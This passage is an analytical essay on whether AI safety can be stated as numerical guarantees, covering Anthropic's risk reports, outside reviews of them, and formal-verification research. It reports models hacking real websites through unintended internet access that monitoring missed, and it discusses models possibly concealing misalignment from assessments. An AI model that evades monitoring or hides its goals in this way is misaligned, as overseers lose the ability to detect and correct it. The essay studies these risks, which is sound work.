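Here M_i is a kind of misalignment (known, unknown and pervasive, or unknown and confined to particular contexts), and u_i is the fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition but useful only if somebody can measure its terms.

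Readers can correctly understand the same words and still assign them very different numbers. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards prevent three-quarters of the harm. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%. Multiplying the probability by the fraction of harm not prevented gives 0.025% for the first reader and 2.25% for the second, a 90-fold difference.

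The first six claims in Anthropic's argument imply that the risk they cover is "very low", but Anthropic rates it as "low" to allow for doubt about the argument. This is like adding doubt about the assumptions to δ, except that the change is verbal and readers can't tell how much doubt it covers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated research but found that the report did not adequately support it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities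 were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions.

A best estimate can be low even when the evidence can't rule out a high value. If a developer tests 20 responses and none is harmful, the best estimate of the failure rate may well be near zero, but the 95% upper bound is 14%. METR agreed with Anthropic's estimate but found that the evidence didn't support a bound.

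There is also direct evidence that monitoring can miss a lot. Mowshowitz points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed this only in a later review, which it began because of events at OpenAI.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies across the AI industry make claims about losing control of AI that are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish more evidence before anyone tries to audit structured safety claims. That order is reasonable for loss of control, but it is a weaker excuse for delaying guarantees where the harm can be counted, as with a chatbot's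 harmful answers, because methods for bounding those already exist.

### Nobody can write down R*

The oldest reason for doubting guarantees is that people can't specify what they value. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out a single component could ruin the result. A mind with human values but no equivalent of boredom might find the one best experience and repeat it forever. A policy that produced that future would satisfy a guarantee computed under a reward function with the same omission. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify what is missing.

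However, a guarantee about R* requires only enough evidence about R* to settle the particular comparison, so nobody has to write R* down. In the earlier example of a robot that stows more plates but breaks a few more, the owner's preferences only had to rule out a harm above a certain size per breakage. Anything else the owner values cancels out if both policies affect it equally. The same cancellation could help in comparing a chatbot with a new version that differs mainly in how it handles medical questions. It could not help with a system that reorganises an economy, because such a system changes nearly everything people care about, including things nobody thought to list. The objection is therefore stronger the more of the world a policy affects.

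Developers can also bound a specific harm instead of overall value, but some harms are hard to define too. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts about the user and the world, so a robust definition would need a very detailed model of both. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but they would then have to determine what a network believes. Narrower harms are easier to define. For example, developers could limit how dangerous the molecules proposed by a medical research AI may be.

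### The assumptions fail where the danger is

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that developers have to train and test a powerful system under safe conditions, and that its alignment must then carry over to very different, dangerous ones. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour guarantees, accept much of this. They say that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume distribution shift.

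Adding the probability that an assumption is false to δ, as suggested earlier, doesn't fully answer the objection, because it ignores how bad each kind of failure is. Suppose a chatbot's guarantee has a 5% chance of being wrong through bad luck in sampling and a 5% chance of being wrong because users' prompts differ from the test prompts. In the first case, the metric's true value typically exceeds the tolerance by only a little, say 0.002. In the second, it might exceed the tolerance by 0.2. The expected excess is then 0.0001 from sampling and 0.01 from the false assumption, which is a hundred times as large even though the two failures are equally likely.

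Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a formal model merely makes them explicit. This is a good answer to a developer who would otherwise release the same model and call harm "unlikely", since that judgment depends on the same beliefs. Someone who thinks the developer shouldn't release the model at all could still object. To address that objection, a guarantee should state how likely each assumption is to fail and how much harm would likely result. The guarantee could also have an expiry date, because an assumption that prompts will stay similar for a month is much easier to believe than one with no end date, and the developer can check it again when the month is over.

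### Bounds become vacuous at scale

Many machine-learning researchers associate guarantees with bounds that are useless for large networks. The reputation comes mostly from bounds that use the training data. Consider a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each. There are 2 to the power of 16 billion such networks, and training picks one of them after looking at the data. The union bound has to cover them all:

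$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1.1\times10^{10}}{2n}}\quad\text{with }m=2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

With n = 4,000 examples, the margin is about 1,200, even though the cost can't exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take more than two trillion independent examples.

Researchers have proved much tighter bounds. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) proved an error bound of about 16% for a small network whose test error was about 3%. This was progress, but few buyers would be satisfied with a bound five times the measured error.

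However, none of this applies to a test on held-out data, because the developer fixes the network before looking at the test responses. So m is 1, and Hoeffding's margin for 4,000 responses is 0.019 regardless of the network's size. The early bounds for learning from demonstrations were vacuous for a different reason: they covered every possible reward function. Bayesian methods have since tightened these bounds considerably, but they require a prior.

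The objection still holds for guarantees that cover every possible input or response. The sound upper bounds on harmful text described earlier were too loose for rare harms, even when responses were very short. Attempts to bound rare harm without sampling still face that problem.

### An average can hide a catastrophe

Some alignment researchers think a probabilistic guarantee is the wrong goal, even if it can be computed. A single failure of a powerful system may cause irreversible damage, so they want assurance that the system never fails too badly on any input. Testing can't provide this, because users and changing circumstances will expose the system to far more situations than testers can try, and some failures are too hard for testers to find.

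There are about 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000, so a guarantee that covers every input seems impossible. It is more plausible if it covers only malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something harmful, and not ordinary incompetence. A network that produces random text is incompetent on every input but never malign. Many networks may therefore satisfy "never malign" easily, and that slack would make a proof more feasible. But a verifier needs a definition of "malign" that it can apply to every possible input. If that definition is a careful person's judgement, each application is slow and expensive.

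A probabilistic guarantee can bound the probability of catastrophe instead of the average cost, but sampling alone won't support a strict enough bound. Suppose people will accept a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year from a system that takes a billion actions a day. Each action's probability of causing a catastrophe must then be at most about 3 in 10¹⁶. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 10¹⁶ tests without a catastrophe.

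The number of tests needed depends on how many actions could be catastrophic. If the system's permissions limit irreversible actions to 100 a year, each can have a failure probability as high as one in a million. About three million tests would then be enough, provided that they resemble the real cases and the system can't recognise them as tests. Restricting what a system can do can therefore strengthen a guarantee far more than improving the statistics. The hard part is then showing that the other 365 billion actions are reversible, including in combination.

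### Progress in deep learning has been empirical

In *Nobody's on the Ball on AGI Alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner raised the practical researcher's objection to Paul Christiano's attempt to develop formal arguments about what a network's internals imply for its behaviour. Aschenbrenner argued that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, rough fixes and intuition, with little help from sophisticated theory, and expected alignment to go the same way.

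This could well be right as a forecast about which research will produce better-behaved models, but it is a weak argument against stating guarantees. Doctors often don't know how a drug works, but researchers can still run a trial and report the drug's effect with a confidence interval. Likewise, a developer can train with any rough fix that works and then run the safety tests described earlier. Most of the work by Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Philip Thomas takes a similar approach, since their algorithms require no theory of why the network behaves as it does.

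Dalrymple and colleagues defend theory more directly by citing the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theoretical understanding, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade, though better materials and inspection presumably deserve some of the credit. The comparison also partly supports Aschenbrenner, because engineers built many bridges, and saw many collapse, before the theory was good enough to rely on. Whether AI developers can reasonably learn the same way depends on how bad the early failures are.

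### False comfort, and the word "provable"

Another worry is that readers will remember the number and forget the assumptions. The standard example is the space shuttle. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the whole programme.

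The managers' number gave false comfort, but because it was a number, Feynman could work out what it implied and show that it was absurd. If the managers had written "very low", he would have had nothing to calculate, and the 135 flights could not have proved them wrong. A vague claim can be just as comforting as a number and is harder to refute. Always quoting the figure and its assumptions together is a better guard against false comfort than leaving the figure out.

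A developer who must pass a known test has a reason to train for it. Mowshowitz raises this concern about Anthropic's alignment assessments, and also expects companies to revise a risk threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A guarantee with a fixed threshold τ would face both pressures. Committing to τ in advance and having someone other than the developer hold the test data would give some protection.

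The field's vocabulary has added to the delay. A casual reader could take "provably safe" in the title of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, to mean that nothing can go wrong, but a proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from premises. People who reject guarantees because certainty is impossible are arguing against a position that even Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, doesn't hold. He explicitly says in *AGI Ruin* that he isn't asking for provable alignment or for certainty. He would accept a powerful system that did a crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he complains that current methods can't reach even that standard.

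### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious programme for guarantees is what Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

For an AI system that proposes molecules for new medicines, the world model would predict what each molecule does in the body, and the specification would limit how harmful the molecule may be. The verifier would produce a proof that the limit holds, an upper bound on the probability of exceeding it, or an estimate of that bound that converges with more computation. Developers could train the AI in any way, and nobody would need to understand its internals, as long as the verifier can check what it proposes.

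Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
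| Specification | 1: human judges' intuitions and preferences | 3: hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties | 7: everything that people might want in every context |

The statistical test of a chatbot is near the bottom of both scales. It has no model of what happens after a response, and its cost function comes from annotators' preferences, so it can cover harmful text but not the harm that follows when someone acts on it.

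Unlike an ordinary reward function, the specification must be possible to satisfy completely, so that the system has no reason to keep optimising once it has done so. An AI that maximises an unbounded measure of health always has more to gain from extreme actions, whereas one that must keep the risk of harm below a fixed level gains nothing by lowering it further.

Errors in the world model pass into the guarantee by a simple rule. If a policy provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy satisfies it in reality with probability at least

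$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If errors are independent and occur at a rate of ε = 0.001 per step, the probability of completing a task without an error is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Raising the probability to 99% for 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step. This calculation also requires knowing ε, which matters more for longer tasks.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest avoiding the need to predict them by giving the world model a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. But a large set can make every useful action unacceptable. For example, a kitchen robot that must be safe whatever a person does could hardly carry a knife across the room.

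Andrew Dickson criticised the programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody will obtain strong proofs about AI in the physical world because the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model and initial conditions that nobody can measure well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in their own paper, where they note that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that researchers must infer from data.

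Proponents of guarantees give three general replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model produces a weak guarantee. Second, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, if no model is good enough to show that a system is safe, then presumably no other method can ensure its safety either.

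The first part seems right if the uncertainty is stated honestly. The second is weaker, because a dangerous system needs an accurate model of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do. The dangerous system's model could also be inside a network that no person can read. The third part shows that the difficulty is shared, but doesn't help anyone overcome it. Dickson and his opponents therefore disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that a proof is only as good as its model, but they disagree about how many dangerous applications will have a good model. There will probably be one for robot collision avoidance, but the effect of a chatbot's advice on a society probably won't have one for a long time.

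### Learning from mistakes that can't be undone

In *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018), Vanessa Kosoy argues that researchers need a mathematical theory of agents before they can be confident about aligning a powerful one. The agenda centers on regret bounds, which limit how much return a learning agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start.

Most such bounds assume that every mistake is recoverable. To see why, suppose a robot has a red button and a green one. One gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other destroys the robot, and nothing indicates which is which. If the robot presses red first with probability q, it loses on average a fraction q of the possible return in the world where red is fatal, and at least 1 − q in the world where green is. It therefore loses at least half in one of the two worlds. More time or computing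 power doesn't help, because the robot can only find out which button is fatal by pressing one.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids this problem by letting the agent hand some decisions to an adviser. Kosoy proves a regret bound for environments where some mistakes are irreversible, assuming mainly that the adviser avoids the traps and sometimes takes the best action. The analysis covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses about the world, and the true environment must be among the hypotheses.

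Kosoy has also worked on that last assumption by replacing a single probability distribution with a set of them and planning for the worst one. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this work as one way to handle people and other systems too complex to predict.

These theorems identify what a guarantee has to assume, but none of them gives a number for an existing chatbot. The button example implies that learning about catastrophic risks requires some outside source of information about the traps, not just trial and error.

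### What a lower bound on agreement rules out

If theory could show that alignment guarantees are impossible, the field's reluctance would need no other explanation. The result that comes closest is in Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Nayebi treats alignment as agreement. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. For each objective j, a function f_j gives a score between 0 and 1, and each agent i has its own expectation of that score. The agents exchange messages until, with probability at least 1−δ,

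$$\big|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]-\mathbb{E}_k[f_j]\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all agents }i,k\text{ and all objectives }j$$

The agents may begin with different priors. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any procedure for reaching agreement must exchange at least on the order of

$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

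If we ignore the constant factor, take the logarithm to base 2 and set ε = 0.01, the limit for 100 agents and 1,000 objectives is about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. For eight billion people and a single objective, it is about 53 billion billion bytes, or nearly 7 gigabytes per person. So the theorem does not prevent a committee from agreeing, but it is a serious obstacle to encoding all the values of all humanity. Nayebi similarly concludes that people have to reduce or prioritise the objectives.

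The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary objectives on which people already largely agree may require far fewer resources. Agreement also doesn't ensure safety, since a hundred agents could agree to within 0.01 on a forecast that is badly wrong. The kind of guarantee a hospital wants requires only that a particular policy's metric be acceptable under a stated reward or cost function, not that every pair of people agree about everything.

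Nayebi also shows that when limited agents learn from samples in a very large space of situations, some exploitation of the reward is unavoidable, because finite samples systematically miss rare states with high losses. This agrees with the binomial bounds on rare outputs, and both are reasons to concentrate testing on situations where failure would be serious.

### Attaching probabilities to an argument

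An assurance case with a probability attached to each step is a middle course between proving a theorem and just calling a failure "unlikely". *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an inability argument about cyber misuse, which concludes that a model is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to give attackers much help. For each claim that supports this conclusion, an assessor looks for defeaters, which are reasons the claim could be false even though the evidence is genuine, such as weak prompting during the tests.

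Barrett and colleagues got the probabilities with a Delphi method, in which experts give estimates with reasons, see the others' reasons, and revise. They used language models for all the experts, which makes the exercise easy to repeat. But copies of one language model probably share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training. Barrett and colleagues concluded that confidence is hard to quantify, but that trying to do so can improve the argument by exposing its gaps.

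Even if the probability of each claim is right, the probability that all of them hold depends on whether they fail together. Suppose a conclusion needs six claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all six hold is 74% if their failures are independent, 70% if the failures never overlap, and 95% if they always occur together.

Overlap has the opposite effect when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. Anthropic, for example, concludes from four pieces of evidence that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that it is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and an examination of the training processes each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

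Here is what that step looks like with invented numbers. Suppose that if such misalignment existed, the four lines of evidence would fail to reveal it with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 40% and 20%. If they fail independently, all four miss it with probability

$$0.2\times0.4\times0.4\times0.2=0.64\%$$

If instead a single flaw could defeat all four, such as models being better at concealment than Anthropic believes, the probability could be as high as 20%. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends mostly on a quantity that the verbal version does not state. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. An assurance case with numbers would have to state how probable that is.
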